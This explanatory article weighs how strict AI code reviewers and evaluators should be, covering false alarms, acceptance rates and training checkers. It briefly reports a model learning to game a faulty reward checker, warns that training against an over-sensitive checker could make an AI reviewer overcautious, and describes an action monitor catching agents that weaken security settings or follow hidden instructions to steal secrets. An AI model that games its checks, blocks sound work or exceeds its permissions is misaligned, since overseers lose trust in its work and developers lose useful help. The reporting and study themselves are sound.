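OpenAI deliberately made its code reviewer selective. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues explained that a comment should be worth more to the developer than it costs. They calculate its value as:

chance it is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

The comment is worth making if the result is above zero, meaning the chance that the comment is right exceeds (V + F)/(S + F), where S is the cost saved, V is the cost of checking and F is the cost of a false alarm.

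Suppose that checking a reviewer's comment takes a developer 10 minutes and that a false alarm wastes another 5. A bug that would waste two hours if missed is worth reporting when the reviewer is more than 12 per cent sure of it, and one that would waste 20 minutes when the reviewer is more than 60 per cent sure. A typing error in a code comment that would waste 5 minutes is never worth reporting, even if the reviewer is certain, because checking the report takes longer than the time lost to the error. The simpler threshold rule doesn't produce this last result, because it ignores the time people spend checking warnings that turn out to be right.

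Checking a comment can take considerable time. In a talk on her work with colleagues, Trębacz recalls that she first thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour's investigation that it was right. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain.

Trębacz and colleagues accepted that their AI code reviewer would find slightly fewer problems in return for fewer false alarms. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. For changes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had written by itself, the figure was 46 per cent.

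Newer figures come from open-source projects and a rival company. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on Python projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared suggestions from AI agents and people in 300 projects. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes the company's use of its own reviewer.

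| Reviewer | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, inside the company | Comments that led to a code change | 52.7% |
| Copilot, open-source projects | Comments that someone marked as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor, open-source projects | Comments that someone marked as resolved | 67.2% |
| Codex, open-source projects | Comments that someone marked as resolved | 54.8% |
| AI agents, open-source projects | Code suggestions that developers adopted | 16.6% |
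| People, open-source projects | Code suggestions that developers adopted | 56.5% |
| Anthropic's, inside the company | Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Under 1% |

These figures don't measure what share of comments were right. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without fixing anything, and a finding that an engineer skips doesn't count as incorrect. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) tested another common shortcut, which treats a comment as resolved once someone has changed the line it refers to. In simulated code histories, when the problem remained, this shortcut still classed it as resolved almost three-quarters of the time.

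Unresolved comments are not always false alarms. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 63 of them, developers called the comment factually wrong or a false alarm. In 114, they had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved, and in 112 they explained that the code was intentional.

GitHub, which makes Copilot, has also moved towards fewer false alarms. GitHub writes in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that it aimed for thoroughness when it started building the reviewer in 2024, but now believes that "silence is better than noise". Copilot makes no comment in 29 per cent of its reviews.

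### Why a checker used in training can be stricter

Trębacz and colleagues want the opposite balance in checkers that score code while a model is still learning. There they try to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if the checker also flags some correct code. Nobody has to spend ten minutes investigating each alarm, and wrongly rejecting one attempt out of many wastes relatively little. The checker can also have extra information about the task, so it doesn't need to guess what the programmer intended.

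Some of the research that Gupta and Joshi reviewed supports this choice. In one experiment, researchers gave a model deliberately unreliable rewards for its code. The model scored 20.8 with accurate rewards, 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were missed defects. Missed defects do far more damage if the model learns how to cause them. When researchers built a checker that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the model answered only 0.6 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 85.6 per cent under an accurate checker.

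A training checker can be too strict to be useful. In another study, fixing a checker's false rejections raised the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5. If a checker rejects every attempt at a task, as many did in the tests by Yin and colleagues, the model learns nothing about that task because every attempt receives the same reward.

Strict training checks may also affect reviews that people read. The same OpenAI model writes code and reviews it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that training it to satisfy an over-sensitive checker could make its reviews overcautious. An AI reviewer could then become too strict without ever being penalised for missing defects.

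### When real failures are rare

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low, as with the going-concern warnings in Taiwan. Suppose an AI product generates 100,000 outputs, of which 100 (0.1 per cent) are bad. The table compares two invented checkers. The last column assumes that an analyst has time to read 200 flagged outputs and chooses them at random if there are more.

| Checker | Bad outputs flagged (of 100) | Good outputs flagged (of 99,900) | Share of flags that are right | Bad outputs the analyst finds |
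|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, with a 1% false-alarm rate | 90 | 999 | 8% | About 17 |
| Catches 70%, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 70 | 100 | 41% | 70 |

An analyst with limited time finds four times as many bad outputs with the less sensitive checker. With unlimited time, the analyst would find more with the more sensitive one, but would have to read 1,089 flagged outputs to find 90 bad ones.

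MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, had a problem with false alarms from its automated evaluators. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of them, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as biased framing, mathematical errors or excessive praise. Analysts use the flags to decide whether the product needs changing, while a separate system screens pupils' messages as they arrive. Rohlfs and colleagues concluded that even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate swamps the real failures. Having many evaluators makes this worse. If each of the 21 wrongly flagged 1 per cent of good outputs, and their mistakes were independent, about 19 per cent of good outputs would get at least one flag.

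In six months, the evaluators reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second AI model disagreed with 94 per cent of those reports. On a test set of 2,482 invented cases, the evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were right. Some rules were too mechanical. For example, the evaluator for excessive praise failed any response with three praising phrases close together, even if the response praised something specific and then corrected the pupil's work.

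Rohlfs and colleagues rewrote many of the rules so that only clear or widespread failures counted, and chose the best AI model for each evaluator. For most evaluators, they also required several runs of the same model (up to five) to agree before raising a flag. On the same test cases, the new evaluators raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct. False alarms fell from 3,978 to 45 while correct flags rose, so the evaluators had become both more lenient and better at telling good outputs from bad ones.

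The improvement will probably be smaller on new material, because the team chose the settings using the same test cases. The team also checked that the new evaluators caught all 570 severe failures in another invented set, but this shows little about milder ones. If a single run caught a borderline failure 80 per cent of the time and the runs were independent, all five would catch it only 33 per cent of the time.

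### Do people ignore a noisy reviewer?

People can miss real warnings among false alarms because they don't have time to read them all. A stronger claim is that people stop trusting a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, and then ignore its good warnings or switch it off. Useless warnings would then cause people to miss more defects, as in Takáts's model of banks that report every transaction.

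Much of the support for the claim that people bypass noisy AI reviewers is assertion or anecdote. Trębacz and colleagues (2025) state that people will bypass a noisy system, but give no data. In a customer story, OpenAI reports that engineers at the software company Datadog often ignored earlier AI review tools because they found the suggestions too shallow or noisy. OpenAI has an interest in that comparison because it sells a competing tool.

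Coding agents that ask their users for permission provide more direct evidence. In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues reported that frequent requests led users to turn off the restrictions altogether or approve actions they didn't understand. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" had written rules that let a whole class of commands through unchecked. This shows that people will weaken a safeguard that interrupts them too often, though answering requests for permission isn't quite the same as reading mistaken warnings from a reviewer.

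Developers also leave many AI comments unanswered. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, 93 per cent of unresolved comments received no reply. Zhong and colleagues found that 85 to 87 per cent of the discussions that an AI agent started ended with its first comment. Some of those developers may have ignored the agent, and others may have fixed the problem without replying.

Other evidence suggests that people keep paying attention. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 89 per cent of those asked about AI comments said they check whether the comments are valid. Rohlfs and colleagues cite research on product warnings which found that warnings can make people more vigilant. A proper test would give similar teams reviewers with different false-alarm rates and count the real problems that each team missed. None of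 these studies did that, so it is plausible that false alarms lead teams to miss real problems, but the size of the effect is unknown.

A reviewer that comments rarely can also lead to missed defects, if people treat the absence of comments as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz says in her talk that some people at OpenAI have already begun to rely on the reviewer this way. The company monitors how many problems still get through, and Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer changes now need a later bug fix, though they don't give figures.

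### Who feels the cost of each error

The people who choose or adjust these reviewers are often the ones most directly affected by false alarms. Developers can ignore a code reviewer or stop using it, and MagicSchool's own analysts have to read the flags. A customer who later loses data because of a bug, or a pupil who gets a misleading answer, usually has no say in how strict the reviewer is. They are like investors who rely on an auditor paid by the company. Companies that sell AI reviewers therefore have a commercial reason to make them lenient, and a moderate penalty for missed defects might correct that.

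OpenAI's reviewer of agent actions had to satisfy both researchers, who wanted few interruptions, and the company's security teams, who wanted it to stop dangerous actions. It approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives. On invented test cases, it denied 90.3 per cent of actions in which an agent had gone too far on its own, such as by weakening security settings, and 99.3 per cent of those involving hidden instructions to steal secrets or run harmful code.
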